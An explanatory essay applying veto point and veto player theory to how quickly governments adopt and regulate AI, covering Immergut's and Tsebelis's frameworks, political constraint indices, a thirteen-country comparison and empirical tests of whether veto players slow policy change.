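# Veto Points in Government and the Pace of AI: When Delay Protects and When It Endangers

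## What veto points are and what they could slow

A veto point is a stage in a decision at which someone can stop a proposal. A veto player is a person, party or body that must agree before a policy can change. Most governments have several of both. A bill may have to pass a cabinet, two chambers of parliament and a president, and then survive a court challenge or a referendum. A new computer system may need approval from a budget holder, a lawyer and a security officer before officials can use it. Political scientists have long argued that the more veto points and veto players a government has, the harder its policies are to change. Montesquieu and James Madison, in his defence of the American constitution, made versions of this argument before these terms existed.

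Veto points could slow both government adoption of artificial intelligence (AI) and AI regulation. Government AI adoption is the use of AI by public bodies in their own work, from tools that draft letters to systems that decide benefit claims. AI regulation is the set of binding rules governments make on how anyone, public or private, builds or uses AI. Delay in either might spare a country a bad system or a badly drafted law, but it might also leave the country open to harm that a quicker government would have dealt with.

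### Stages and actors

*Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results* (Immergut, 1990) uses the idea of veto points to explain why doctors had more success resisting national health insurance in some countries than in others. In 1929 the governments of Sweden, France and Switzerland did no more for health insurance than subsidise voluntary schemes. By 1970 Sweden had national health insurance and salaried hospital doctors, France had national insurance and controls on doctors' fees, and Swiss politicians had tried many times to pass national insurance and failed. Elite private doctors had objected in all three countries. The strength of the profession does not explain these results, because Swedish doctors lost the most even though they were the scarcest of the three groups and well over 90% of them belonged to a single association.

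Immergut found the explanation in the stages a proposal had to pass. In Sweden the Social Democrats could count on parliament's support, so the cabinet's decision was in effect final and doctors had nowhere else to object. French governments before 1958 depended on shifting coalitions, and doctors sat in several of the parties those coalitions needed, which made parliament the veto point. The constitution of 1958 let the executive legislate by decree, so doctors could no longer block reforms in parliament, though their views had not changed. Within two years de Gaulle's government had imposed fee controls and full-time hospital practice, even though an absolute majority in each chamber put forward rival bills.

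In Switzerland, the veto point was the referendum. In 1949, voters rejected a law on tuberculosis screening and compulsory insurance for low earners, although one chamber had approved it unanimously and the other had come three votes short of unanimity. So when officials returned to health insurance in 1961, they left out compulsory cover and fee limits from the start to avoid a referendum. A veto point can therefore shape policy even when nobody uses it, and a count of recorded vetoes will miss the bills that ministers never wrote for fear of a veto.

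*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) focuses on veto players, the actors who must agree before a policy can change. Institutional veto players, such as a president or a second chamber, hold their power under the constitution. Partisan veto players are the parties in a coalition government, any of which can refuse a bill. This lets Tsebelis compare systems as different as a presidential one and a parliamentary coalition, because both require several actors with different aims to agree.

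Veto points and veto players overlap a good deal. Immergut (2010), in *Political Institutions*, described veto points as institutional veto players seen from another angle, and added that the points "by themselves do not veto anything"; opponents of a measure use them. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, treats the referendum as adding another veto player, the median voter, whose wishes lawmakers have to satisfy, whereas Immergut treats it as a tool for anyone who can force a vote. Swiss chiropractors, for example, collected nearly 400,000 signatures on a petition and won insurance cover for their treatments, despite the medical association's protests. Studying veto players is more useful for working out how far a policy can move, and studying veto points for identifying who will stop it and where.

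Both scholars wrote mainly about legislation, but the same reasoning applies, imperfectly, inside a ministry. A security or legal review is a bureaucratic veto point if an official can use it to refuse or stall an AI system. Unlike a political party, though, a reviewer has no manifesto, and may hold up a system out of caution or because of a heavy workload, without any view on how much AI the government should use.

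### What should make policy hard to move

Tsebelis compares every proposal with the status quo, the policy that stays in force if nobody agrees on a new one. The winset is the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo. A small winset allows only small changes, and an empty one allows none. Tsebelis uses "policy stability" to mean the difficulty of moving policy far from the status quo. The term does not mean political calm or good results. Tsebelis expects policy stability to lead to political instability, because a government that cannot respond to events may fall.

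Three predictions follow.

- **Number.** Each extra player whose consent a change requires can remove options from the winset and can never add any. More veto players mean a winset that is smaller or, at best, the same.
- **Distance.** As players move further apart along the same line, the winset again shrinks or stays as it was.
- **Cohesion.** The more united each collective player is within, the more stable the policy.

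Veto player theory predicts that, under simple majority rule, a divided chamber can change policy more than a united one, which surprises most people. A divided chamber contains more possible majorities for a proposer to assemble. Tsebelis expresses this with the "yolk", a small sphere at the centre of the members' positions. If the yolk has radius *r* and the status quo lies at distance *d* from its centre, every policy that could win a majority lies within *d* + 2*r* of that centre. If all members hold the same position, *r* is zero and the limit falls to *d*. The effect needs at least two policy dimensions, since on a single line the median member of an odd-numbered chamber settles the outcome. Tsebelis (2000) showed in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* that the effect reverses when a body decides by a qualified majority such as two-thirds. Unity then increases the range of policies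 that can defeat the status quo, because the member whose vote completes the two-thirds stands closer to the middle.

### A worked example

Suppose permitted government AI use is measured on a scale from 0 (none) to 10 (any), and the status quo is 2. Three veto players must all agree to any change. Their ideal points, the policies each would choose alone, are 4, 6 and 9. Each player prefers whichever of two policies is closer to its ideal point.

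With the status quo at 2, each player accepts any policy closer to their own position than the status quo is. The player at 4 accepts anything between 2 and 6, the player at 6 anything between 2 and 10, and the player at 9 anything above 2. The winset is the range that all three accept, which is between 2 and 6.

| Ideal point of the new player | What the new player would accept | Winset with four players |
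|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 to 8 | 2 to 6, as before |
| 3 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | empty |

The newcomer at 5 changes nothing. Tsebelis calls this the absorption rule: a new veto player positioned between existing ones adds no constraint, because it accepts any change that the outer players accept. The newcomer at 1 wants less AI than the government already permits, and adding it is enough to freeze the policy. The number of veto players rises from three to four in all three rows, so an observer who knew only the count could say very little about the newcomer's effect.

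The position of the status quo matters just as much. Suppose the rules already stood at 7. The original three players could not agree on any change, because the player at 9 would veto a move down and the other two would veto a move up. The same is true of any status quo between 4 and 9, and the wider the gap between the outermost players, the larger the range of rules they cannot change. The same three players may therefore be able to change the rules on one AI question but not on another.

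Where the policy lands within the winset depends on who makes the proposal. If the player at 9 can make the others a take-it-or-leave-it offer, that player will propose a policy just short of 6. With the same power, the player at 4 would propose 4 and get it.

A winset measures how far a policy can move, not how long the change takes. A narrower range of acceptable deals probably takes longer to find, but that is an assumption added to the theory. Tsebelis's framework also gives no weight to a chamber that can only postpone a bill, such as the British House of Lords, although his earlier work with Jeannette Money found cases in which such upper chambers killed bills by delaying them until an election. Because AI changes within months, the power to postpone may matter more than the framework allows.

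### Why adoption and regulation can part ways

A country's veto players differ by policy area. Tsebelis pointed out that the United States has three veto players for ordinary laws but leaves monetary policy to a single independent agency, while Scandinavian countries, whose general structure is simpler, bring employers and unions into decisions on pay. A study of such an area should therefore count the veto players in that area, which for AI means making two counts.

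Regulating AI normally requires a statute or a formal rule, and the veto players are coalition parties, legislative chambers, presidents and sometimes courts. Adopting AI within government often needs no new law. A tax office with a budget and existing legal powers can buy a system to sort its letters unless its own lawyers, data-protection staff or security reviewers stop the purchase. So a parliament can argue over an AI bill for years while the tax office installs one tool after another. Conversely, a government with a solid majority could pass an AI law within a session, and its hospitals could then wait two years for security approval of a note-taking program.

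A veto also has opposite effects in the two fields. If an agency does not yet use AI, blocking an approval keeps AI out, but if a country has no AI law, blocking a bill leaves developers and users as free as they were. Having many veto points therefore does not necessarily mean being cautious about AI, and an official who welcomes delay in one field may deplore it in the other.

A law that requires public bodies to assess the risks of an automated decision system before using it regulates AI and also adds a bureaucratic veto point to adoption. Divisions among lawmakers can also affect adoption less directly, by changing how much freedom officials have, but scholars disagree about the direction of the effect. Thomas Hammond and Jack Knott argued that divided lawmakers leave officials freer, because a majority to overrule them is hard to assemble and officials can play their political superiors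 off against one another. Terry Moe, partly with Michael Caldwell, argued that lawmakers who share power write detailed procedures into statutes to constrain agencies they may not control later. Tsebelis thinks the conflict is more apparent than real, and that the outcome depends on how far the veto players agree when they draft the law. If that is right, a fragmented constitution could produce quick AI adoption in one agency and very slow adoption in another, and finding out which would require reading each agency's rules.

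### Four combinations of speed

Two fields and two speeds make four possible situations, each with its own danger. The table lists hypothetical ways each situation could arise.

| Adoption | Regulation | How a government could get there | What might go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | One party controls the legislature, and agencies buy freely | Mistakes spread through many offices before anyone has tested them, and the next government rewrites the rules |
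| Fast | Slow | Lawmakers are deadlocked, and agencies rely on powers they already have | Officials apply AI to benefits, policing or tax with no rules made for it, and private users face none either |
| Slow | Fast | A solid majority passes laws, while internal reviews pile up | People with little experience of AI write and enforce the rules, and staff turn to tools that nobody has cleared |
| Slow | Slow | Lawmakers and reviewers both hold things up | Old rules fit the world less and less, and rivals, criminals or powerful firms gain on a state that neither uses AI well nor governs it |

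Fast adoption with slow regulation looks like the worst of these for a citizen harmed by an automated decision, though older law on discrimination or administrative fairness may cover part of the gap. A government that is slow at both can learn from other countries' failures without suffering them itself, but it may not do so. Its weakness is strategic exposure, the added vulnerability of a state that adopts or regulates AI late.

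Tsebelis insists that the ability to change policy quickly is neither good nor bad in itself. Whether people should want policy to be hard to change depends on whether they like the status quo. But he identifies two situations in which quick decisions are valuable: when an outside shock disrupts something that was working well, and when failing to decide leads to something worse than the old status quo. AI could bring about either. A rule on evidence or fraud may stay the same word for word while AI changes what it does in practice, an effect known as policy drift. A veto that keeps the rule's wording intact then no longer preserves what its user meant to preserve.

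### A question that evidence could answer

Judging a particular government requires a version of the general worry that could turn out false. That means asking whether there is delay, whether veto points cause it, and what harm the delay prevents or allows.

Measuring delay requires a start date, an end date and a comparison, such as another country that faced the same proposal or another technology handled by the same agency. Without these, calling a process slow may mean only that it took longer than supporters of the proposal wanted.

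It is harder to show that a veto point caused a delay. In Tsebelis's account, the potential for change does not guarantee change. A government with a single veto player may keep its policy because that player is content, because there is no money, or because nobody has asked for anything different. A slow government with few veto players is therefore no evidence against the theory, but a large policy change by veto players who stood on opposite sides of the status quo would be. To recognise such a case, researchers have to know beforehand what the players wanted, and here Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, saw a permanent danger of circular reasoning. Researchers tend to infer preferences from the behaviour they are trying to explain, and with enough freedom to do so they can produce a veto-player explanation for almost anything. Ganghof's example is a study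 of British pension reform, in which a government that was powerful on paper had made concessions, and the researcher kept the explanation by splitting the executive into several players. The same temptation will arise with AI whenever a project stalls and somebody assumes that a person must have blocked it. The claim is sounder if whoever makes it can identify the stage at which the project was blocked, the person who used that stage to block it, and an objection on record before the decision.

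Whether a veto point prevented or caused harm depends on what would have happened without it. Evidence that it protected people must show that the system or bill it blocked would have done damage, perhaps because a similar one did so elsewhere. Evidence that it left people exposed to harm must show that an earlier decision would have averted a loss, and that the officials or lawmakers concerned would have decided well.

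## Counting a state's veto points

AI laws and government purchases of AI need separate counts. The count for a law or other binding rule takes four steps.

1. List the institutions whose consent the constitution requires, usually a lower house and sometimes an upper house or a president. Keep a separate note of any body that can only delay.
2. Add the governing parties. Where disciplined parties control a chamber, put them on the list in its place, or the same votes will count twice.
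3. Remove every player that others absorb, meaning one that would accept any change the rest accept.
4. Add courts, referendums and state or regional governments, but only where they can block this particular decision.

A German federal law on police use of facial recognition, for example, must pass the Bundestag, and many federal laws also need the consent of the Bundesrat, where the state governments sit. The coalition that took office in May 2025 consists of the CDU, its Bavarian sister party the CSU, and the SPD, and these three parties count in place of the Bundestag. If the CDU and CSU want the same thing, they count as one. The Bundesrat doesn't count if enough states would accept whatever the coalition agrees. The Federal Constitutional Court still counts because it can annul the law. The total therefore ranges from three to five under the same constitution, depending on what the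 players want.

Much of the AI regulation that applies in Germany and France comes from the European Union. For those rules, the list of veto points has to start with the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote.

### Henisz's political constraint index

Researchers who compare many countries cannot count veto points by hand for each law, so they use ready-made measures. *POLCON_2005 Codebook* (Henisz, 2005) describes one built with investors in mind, who want to know how easily a government could change the rules that affect them. It runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means policy is harder to change.

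Henisz starts with an executive and a single legislative chamber. Their two preferred policies and the status quo are each equally likely to fall anywhere on a line from 0 to 1. On average the three points divide the line into quarters, and they can fall in six orders. In two of these, the status quo lies between the players' preferred policies, so they cannot agree on any change and the constraint is 1. In the other four, both players want to move policy in the same direction, the policies they would both accept cover half the line, and the constraint is 1/2. The average across the six orders is 2/3. The same reasoning gives 4/5 for three independent players, 13/15 for four and 19/21 for five. The second player therefore adds 0.67 to the constraint, and the fifth adds less than 0.04.

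Henisz then adjusts for parties, using the chance that two members drawn at random from a chamber belong to different parties. With *N* seats in all and *n* seats for each party, this fractionalisation is

*F* = 1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

Henisz counts a chamber as aligned with the executive if the executive's party is the largest in the chamber or belongs to its ruling coalition. For an aligned chamber he uses *F*, because a divided majority is harder to hold together than a united one. For an opposed chamber he uses 1 − *F*, because a divided opposition is less able to resist the executive. The resulting figure is *T* in the table, and if there are two chambers, *T* is the average of their figures.

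| Bodies that count besides the executive | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Lower house | 2/3 × *T* |
| Both houses | 4/5 × *T* |
| One or both houses, plus either courts or regions | 2/3 + 2/15 × *T* |
| Lower house, courts and regions | 4/5 + 1/15 × *T* |
| Both houses, courts and regions | 4/5 + 0.105 × *T* |

Version III of the index ignores courts and regions, so it uses only the first three rows. Version V uses all six.

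In the United Kingdom, Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons in July 2024, the Conservatives 121, the Liberal Democrats 72, and small parties and independents the rest. That makes *F* about 0.55. Henisz does not count the House of Lords, which can only delay most bills, so the British score on version III is 2/3 × 0.55, or 0.37. Version V adds the courts, which doubles the score to 0.74, even though British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament.

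When *F* is above one half, the adjustment for parties makes a hostile chamber count as less of an obstacle than a friendly one. If the same House of Commons were opposed to the government, for example, version III would fall from 0.37 to 0.30. Henisz's reasoning about splintered oppositions may hold for some parliaments, but few ministers would expect losing their majority to make governing easier.

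### The "checks" count

The Database of Political Institutions, which the Inter-American Development Bank maintains, has a simpler measure called CHECKS. It is a whole number, and Cruz, Keefer and colleagues (2025), in *DPI2023 Database of Political Institutions*, set out the rules. A country scores 1 if its legislature or its chief executive does not face competitive elections. Any other country gets one point for each of the following:

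- having a chief executive;
- choosing that executive by competitive election;
- opposition control of the legislature;
- in a presidential system, each legislative chamber, unless the president's party has a lower-house majority and voters choose between closed party lists;
- in a parliamentary system, each coalition party that the government needs for its majority, leaving out the prime minister's own party if lists are closed;
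- in either system, each allied or coalition party whose economic position is closer to the main opposition party's than to that of the executive's party.

The United Kingdom scores 3, with one point each for the prime minister, the competitive election and Labour. The United States scores 4, for a president, a competitive election and two chambers, or 5 when the opposition controls the legislature. China and Saudi Arabia score 1.

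Closed lists matter because a leader who controls the list can end a rebel's career, so the party is unlikely to resist its leader. However, the rules give no point for courts, regions or referendums, and in parliamentary systems they give no separate point for an upper house, so Germany's score is no higher when the chancellor needs the Bundesrat's consent.

### Thirteen countries compared

The exact scores change with elections and are published in data files. Wharton's *The Political Constraint Index (POLCON) Dataset* offers a 2025 release of Henisz's index, which changes how the veto-point data are constructed. *The Database of Political Institutions (DPI)* (Cruz, Keefer and colleagues, 2026) provides the current CHECKS values, published in March 2026 and running to 2023. The table gives the codings behind version V and the range of scores they allow, not the scores themselves. The codings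 are for 2004, or 2001 for regions, the last years in Henisz's codebook. The final column lists what an assessor should check before relying on the codings.

| Country | Bodies Henisz counts besides the executive | Range on version V | What to look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Both houses, courts, states | 0.80–0.90 | Congress can override a presidential veto by two-thirds in each house |
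| United Kingdom | Lower house, courts | 0.67–0.80 | Courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament |
| Germany | Lower house, courts, states | 0.80–0.87 | The Bundesrat does not count as an upper house |
| France | Both houses, courts | 0.67–0.80 | The National Assembly can overrule the Senate on ordinary laws |
| Japan | Both houses, courts | 0.67–0.80 | The lower house can overrule the upper by two-thirds |
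| Brazil | Both houses, states | 0.67–0.80 | Courts last counted in 1993, but the Supreme Federal Court can strike down laws |
| South Africa | Both houses, provinces | 0.67–0.80 | Courts last counted in 1996, but the Constitutional Court can strike down laws |
| India | Both houses, courts | 0.67–0.80 | States do not count, though they run their own police |
| Singapore | Lower house, courts | 0.67–0.80 | One party has governed since independence |
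| Saudi Arabia | None | 0 | Royal decrees make law, so any resistance comes from inside the court and ministries |
| Switzerland | Both houses, courts, cantons | 0.80–0.90 | Voters can reject a law by referendum |
| South Korea | Lower house, courts | 0.67–0.80 | President and Assembly may belong to rival parties |
| China | Lower house | 0–0.67 | With one party in the chamber, *F* is zero and so is the score |

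Eight of the thirteen countries share the same range, including Singapore and India, whose governments face very different opposition. Counting courts as a veto point gives a value of at least two-thirds under the formula, regardless of party makeup. Version III is more informative for Singapore because it comes close to zero when one party holds nearly every seat.

The gaps for Brazil and South Africa probably come from the test for an independent judiciary. Henisz requires both limits on the executive and a good rating for law and order, which reflects how far citizens accept the country's institutions. A country with a high crime rate can fail that test even if its judges still strike down laws.

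The Wharton ESG Initiative's *The ESG Initiative presents an update to the POLCON dataset*, which runs to 2021, reports an average index of about 0.75 for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and about 0.4 for the world. Russia scores 0. The Philippines' score fell by 0.73 between 2016 and 2021, which the update attributes to the election of Rodrigo Duterte, although the country's constitution did not change in those years. Because a score can change this much within one presidential term, treating an old score as a fixed trait of a country can lead to serious errors.

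### Finding the real veto players

Ganghof identified three problems in every such count: deciding who the veto players are, deciding whether to treat them as equals, and finding out what they want. China shows how hard the first can be. On both measures it has a single unchecked ruler, but its ministries and provinces delay central plans, bargain over them and carry them out selectively. Even naming the ruler is difficult. Cruz and colleagues consider the holders of four top offices and track whichever one their sources describe as most powerful. Deng Xiaoping held none of those offices, so he never appears as China's chief executive.

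Whether a Chinese ministry counts as a veto player should depend on what happens when it refuses. If the party leadership can and would overrule it or dismiss the minister, the ministry is a veto point but not a veto player. But leaders have limited time, and a ministry's refusal may be final on matters they leave alone. Seven agencies jointly issued China's 2023 rules on generative AI, and their signatures don't show which of them could have stopped the rules. A sensible count for China would be one veto player on questions the leadership has taken up and several veto points on the details it has delegated. To count a ministry as a full veto player, an assessor would need a case in which the leadership let its refusal stand.

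Minority governments, whose parties hold fewer than half the seats, raise the opposite difficulty. The opposition has the votes to defeat a bill, but Tsebelis does not count it as a veto player. He expects a minority government to sit near the centre of the party system and control the agenda, so that some opposition party will always prefer the government's proposal to the status quo.

That holds only if parties accept any improvement, however small. Ganghof points out that an opposition party may demand more in return for its support, because helping the government succeed can lose it votes. He measures this with a "sacrifice ratio", which is the greatest distance from its ideal policy that the party will accept, divided by the distance from that ideal to the status quo.

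Suppose again that permitted government AI use runs from 0 to 10 and the status quo is 2. A minority government wants 4, and the opposition party whose support it needs wants 8. With a ratio of 1, the opposition accepts anything better than 2, so the government gets its 4. With a ratio of 0.5, the opposition accepts only offers within 3 points of its ideal, so the government has to offer 5. With a ratio below one-third, the opposition insists on more than 6 and the government would rather stay at 2, so the rules don't change even though both parties want to permit more AI use.

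The indices handle minority governments poorly. Henisz treats a minority cabinet as aligned with the chamber if its party is the largest there. In a parliament with *F* at 0.75, that coding gives a version III score of 1/2, while coding the same chamber as opposed would give 1/6. The CHECKS rules count a party that supports the cabinet from outside as opposition, however much the cabinet depends on it. When counting by hand, it is better to ask how many partners the government could choose from. A party belongs on the list if it alone could supply the missing votes, but if any of three parties could, none of them has a veto alone.

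It is easy to drop courts from the count too soon. Tsebelis expects them not to count separately from the governing parties, because parties choose judges whose views they know. Ganghof offers German tax law as a counterexample. Parties and judges there both believe in taxing different kinds of income equally, but parties also have budgets to balance and elections to win, so they keep passing unequal taxes. The Constitutional Court considers only what is legally defensible, and it became a crucial veto player on tax. Parties and judges could split in the same way over AI in policing, if both favour privacy but the government is reluctant to switch off particular cameras.

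### Treating unlike vetoes as equal

Adding up veto players treats them all as about equally obstructive. Ganghof found that indices include between two and ten kinds of veto player and rank countries quite differently, so at least one index is likely to correlate with whatever a researcher is studying. One widely used index of constitutional structures gives strong federalism and strong upper houses twice the weight of a presidency or a referendum. Ganghof saw no clear theoretical reason for this, and it raised the scores of the United States and Switzerland, the two countries that best fitted the argument of the index's creators.

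Upper houses alone differ a great deal in how restrictive they are. Ganghof and Eppner (2016), in *Equilibrium Veto Players*, compared eight institutions with absolute or nearly absolute vetoes and gave each a point for every feature that makes it more restrictive, such as disciplined parties or the power to dismiss the cabinet. The German Bundesrat scored 2 out of 6 and Japan's upper house 4. The Bundesrat scored lower partly because each German state must cast all its votes the same way, so a national party cannot simply order its members to vote no. This reasoning is debatable, because a state whose coalition is divided usually abstains, and an abstention in the Bundesrat has the effect of a vote against.

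It also matters who sits in the chamber. In Australia, small parties and independents held the deciding votes in the Senate for most of the four decades after 1962. They had little to gain from making a government fail, because they had almost no chance of forming one, and they feared a reputation for obstruction. Ganghof therefore doubted the common practice of coding the Senate as a hostile veto player. The main opposition party would have much more reason to use the same powers if it controlled the chamber.

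### Knowing what the players want

Even a correct list of equal players is of little use for prediction without their positions, which researchers can usually estimate only roughly. The CHECKS rules classify parties as left, centre or right by their economic policy. That may work for a bill on AI and employment, but a party's economic policy may not indicate its position on facial recognition. An assessor studying a single country can make better estimates by reading manifestos, committee evidence and consultation responses from before the bill.

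A party's position on a law also depends on what it believes the law would do, and those beliefs can change quickly. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, the Labor governments of Australia and New Zealand cut theirs too, though they had no general wish to lower taxes on the rich. According to Ganghof, finance ministers had come to believe that high rates would no longer bring the results they wanted. If such a shock changes the minds of all the veto players in a country, their number stops mattering. The Australian cuts became law even though they also needed the Senate's approval. A serious AI failure could have the same effect, and a count based on earlier positions would then overstate how hard the law is to change.

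## Checking whether veto points slow policy at all

A veto count is useful only if governments with more veto players, or more divided veto players, change policy less. Researchers have tested this mainly on labor, welfare and tax laws, because many countries have long records of them. Most of the tests count the reforms a government made in a given period. Reform counts measure delay only roughly, because a government that makes few reforms may still pass the ones it cares about quickly.

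### Counting reforms

In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, Tsebelis (1999) collected laws and decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries between 1981 and 1991, using an International Labour Organization database and an encyclopedia of labour law. Governments produced fewer significant laws when their parties were further apart ideologically, as the theory predicts. They produced more when they lasted longer and when they differed more from the previous government.

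Only 75 laws qualified as significant, about one per country every two years, so a few busy governments could have swayed the result. When Tsebelis analysed each type of cabinet separately, the effect of distance was statistically significant only for minimal winning cabinets, coalitions that would lose their majority if any one party left.

Angelova, Bäck and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (2017). They read more than 1,000 country reports, most of them from the Economist Intelligence Unit, which writes for investors, and recorded about 5,600 reform measures in social, labour, economic and tax policy in 13 countries between about 1985 and 2005. They counted each specific change, such as a new five-day qualifying period for unemployment benefit, as one measure, and excluded vague statements, such as that the government had begun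 to tackle unemployment. The average country introduced 17.7 measures a year.

They measured the distance between parties on a left–right scale built from election manifestos. The governing parties farthest apart on it were separated by 1.1 units on average and 4.6 at most. The table gives the main estimates from several versions of their statistical model.

| Circumstance | Reform measures per year |
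|---|---|
| Recession (the economy shrank over the year) | 26% more |
| Unemployment above 11.6% | 16% more, but possibly by chance |
| Government one unit further from its predecessors | 12% more |
| Governing parties one unit further apart, all cabinets | No clear effect |
| Governing parties one unit further apart, minimal winning cabinets | About 9% fewer |
| Election year | About 20% fewer |

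Across all cabinets, the distance between governing parties had no effect that the researchers could distinguish from zero. They did find an effect in minimal winning cabinets, where predicted reforms fell from about 21 a year when the parties agreed to about 14 when they were as far apart as any in the data.

The type of cabinet determines which parties can block a law. An oversized coalition can outvote a member party whose votes it doesn't need, and a minority government needs votes from an opposition party, which the usual count of veto players leaves out. That count lists every governing party and no others, so it was useful only for minimal winning cabinets, where every party is needed for a majority. These made up only 53% of the cases.

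A result that appears in one subgroup after the overall test has failed deserves some suspicion, since researchers who try enough subgroups will eventually find one that fits by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because critics of the theory had already explained why spare parties and minority governments should behave differently, and the same pattern had appeared in Tsebelis's data on labour laws.

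The study compares each country with itself over time, so it cannot measure the effects of fixed features such as a second chamber or a powerful president. This limit matters more for anyone comparing constitutions, because the study can show what happens when Belgium replaces a united cabinet with a divided one, but not whether Belgium's constitution makes its policymaking slower than Britain's.

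Other tests have produced conflicting results. Tsebelis and Chang, whose work Angelova and colleagues review, found that budgets in 19 rich countries changed less when veto players' positions were further apart. Conley and Bekafigo found only a marginal effect on significant bills in Ireland over half a century.

Boockmann (2006), in *Partisan politics and treaty ratification*, found no support for veto player theory in the ratification of ILO conventions. These conventions ought to suit the theory because their text is fixed, so each country decides only whether and when to ratify. Boockmann estimated how likely countries were to ratify conventions they had not yet ratified. Angelova and colleagues report that the study covered 52 conventions and 17 industrial democracies. The veto player model fitted the data less well than a model in which each minister controls policy in their own field.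 The governing parties' preferences had a very large effect on ratification.

If Boockmann's result holds more widely, an analyst would learn more from knowing which party runs the responsible ministry than from counting the parties in the cabinet. Whether it does is still disputed, because Becher's study of labour market reforms in 20 democracies, which Angelova and colleagues also reviewed, found that other veto players did limit what ministers could do.

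### Timing individual bills

Däubler, in *Veto Players and Welfare State Change*, directly measured how long bills on social benefits spent in the parliaments of Belgium, Germany and the United Kingdom from the late 1980s to the early 2000s. Some came from the cabinet and others from the governing parties' members of parliament. The members' bills took longer when more parties governed, when those parties stood further apart, and when the opposition controlled a second chamber whose consent the bill needed, but none of these conditions slowed the cabinet's bills.

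Cabinet bills also mattered most. They made up 24% of the bills but 62% of the resulting laws, and 96% of them passed, compared with 25% of the members' bills.

Däubler attributes this to cabinets settling their disputes before a bill reaches parliament and taking care over what they send to a hostile chamber. Veto players may therefore still cause delay, but during months of talks between ministries that parliamentary records don't cover. Anyone measuring how long an AI law takes should start from the government's first commitment to legislate, because starting when the bill reaches parliament could miss most of the wait.

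Earlier timing studies had produced conflicting results. Martin and Vanberg found that German and Dutch bills took longer when their issues divided the coalition. Becker and Saalfeld found no delay from veto players, but they assumed that the same factors affect government and private members' bills to the same degree, an assumption that Däubler's results contradict.

### Technology that spreads unless someone stops it

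People and companies can often buy a new technology without the veto players' consent unless a government bans it, and a ban requires that consent.

Milner (2006), in *The Digital Divide*, studied the spread of the internet in roughly 190 countries between 1991 and 2001. In 2000, 12% of the population used the internet in the average democracy and 2% in the average autocracy. Democracies tend to be richer, but income did not explain the whole gap. Among rich countries, the averages were nearly 30% for democracies and 17% for autocracies, and among middle-income countries they were 6% and 2%. Milner also followed each country over time, controlling for income, urbanisation and telephone lines, and estimated that a one-point rise in a country's democracy score was associated with about 3% more users.

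Milner argues that people who expect to lose from a new technology can hold it back only if they have the means. Many autocratic rulers had both the motive and the means. The internet let citizens read uncensored news and organise opposition, and rulers who did not depend on broad public support could tax, filter or ration it. High taxes and a telephone monopoly kept the number of Jordanians online below 30,000 around 2000, and Cuba limited access to a few public institutions. When some members of Turkey's parliament proposed a closed national network, the public showed little interest and the government did not act on the proposal. Companies could also invest more confidently in democracies, where they had less reason to fear that the government would later restrict the network.

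Milner found that the internet spread more slowly in autocracies, which usually have the fewest veto players. That is the opposite of what would happen if fewer vetoes meant faster change. The theory can explain this result if the status quo is a free market in which the technology spreads by itself, because veto players then protect the technology by making a ban harder to pass. But Milner measured democracy, which also brings elections and civil liberties, so the study does not show that veto points made the difference. It also concerns the public's use of the internet, not purchases by ministries, where a veto keeps the technology out.

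In *Internet diffusion and regime type*, Stier repeated the comparison for each year from 1996 to 2013 and found that autocracies had caught up with democracies. By 2013 there was no significant difference between them, and monarchies were ahead of democracies. Stier argues that authoritarian governments adopt the internet at rates similar to those of democracies once its economic benefits outweigh the political risk. A ruler who faces few checks can hold a technology back for years and then promote it quickly, so a measure of institutions taken in one year may be a poor predictor of uptake ten years later.

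Labhard, Lehtimäki and Baccianti (2025), in *Digitalisation, institutions and governance, and diffusion*, covered 100 countries up to 2020 and added fixed broadband. They treated a technology as spreading by contact, much like an infection:

*yearly growth in use = speed × (long-run ceiling − current use)*

Institutions could affect the speed of adoption, the ceiling, or both. A low speed delays adoption, while a low ceiling means that many people never adopt the technology.

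In the full sample, countries with better institutions adopted the internet faster and more widely, and the benefit was greatest where few people were online. The results for broadband were mixed. Within the European Union, where institutions are more alike, most effects were weak. Some estimates linked higher scores for "governance", which combines regulatory quality, the rule of law and control of corruption, to slower growth in broadband. The researchers suggest that excessive regulation may be the reason, but this is a guess, because their score measures the quality of regulation, not its quantity.

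None of these indicators counts vetoes. A country can have honest courts and capable officials whether it has many veto players or few. So when a government is slow to take up a technology, an analyst has to check whether weak administration explains the delay before blaming veto points.

### What happens in a crisis

Reforms rose during recessions, which suggests that bad times can bring divided governments to agree. In the model that separates types of cabinet, a recession raised reforms by about 21%, enough to cancel the effect of roughly two units of distance between parties in a minimal winning coalition. Two units is nearly twice the average distance between the outermost governing parties.

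In *Institutions and Investors* (2001), Andrew MacIntyre compared Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines during the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. He argued that governments with very many or very few veto players do badly in a crisis. Disagreements within Thailand's six-party coalition delayed action on failing finance companies while investors were leaving. In Indonesia, President Suharto could decide alone. His government postponed large building projects and then revived some of them, and investors stopped trusting its announcements. Malaysia's government also faced few checks and unsettled investors with sudden changes. The Philippines, where the president had to work with two legislative chambers, came through better.

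Comparing four countries cannot settle the question, since they also differed in other ways, such as how much they had borrowed abroad before the crisis. But Indonesia shows that the speed of a first decision is a poor measure of how well a government copes, because Suharto's government acted fast and then reversed itself.

The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a more direct test of speed, because many governments faced the same threat within weeks of each other. The best cross-national study for this purpose is *Government Capacity, Societal Trust or Party Preferences* (Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit, 2022), which compares how quickly European countries closed schools and imposed national lockdowns. More centralised countries acted faster, as one would expect if giving regional governments a say slows decisions. So did countries with a separate health ministry or a health minister with medical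 training.

Other results had little to do with vetoes. Countries with more effective governments and more trusting societies acted later. The researchers suggest that governments that saw themselves as capable may have thought it was safe to wait. If so, overconfidence caused some of the slowest responses, and an analyst who attributed them to veto points would be wrong.

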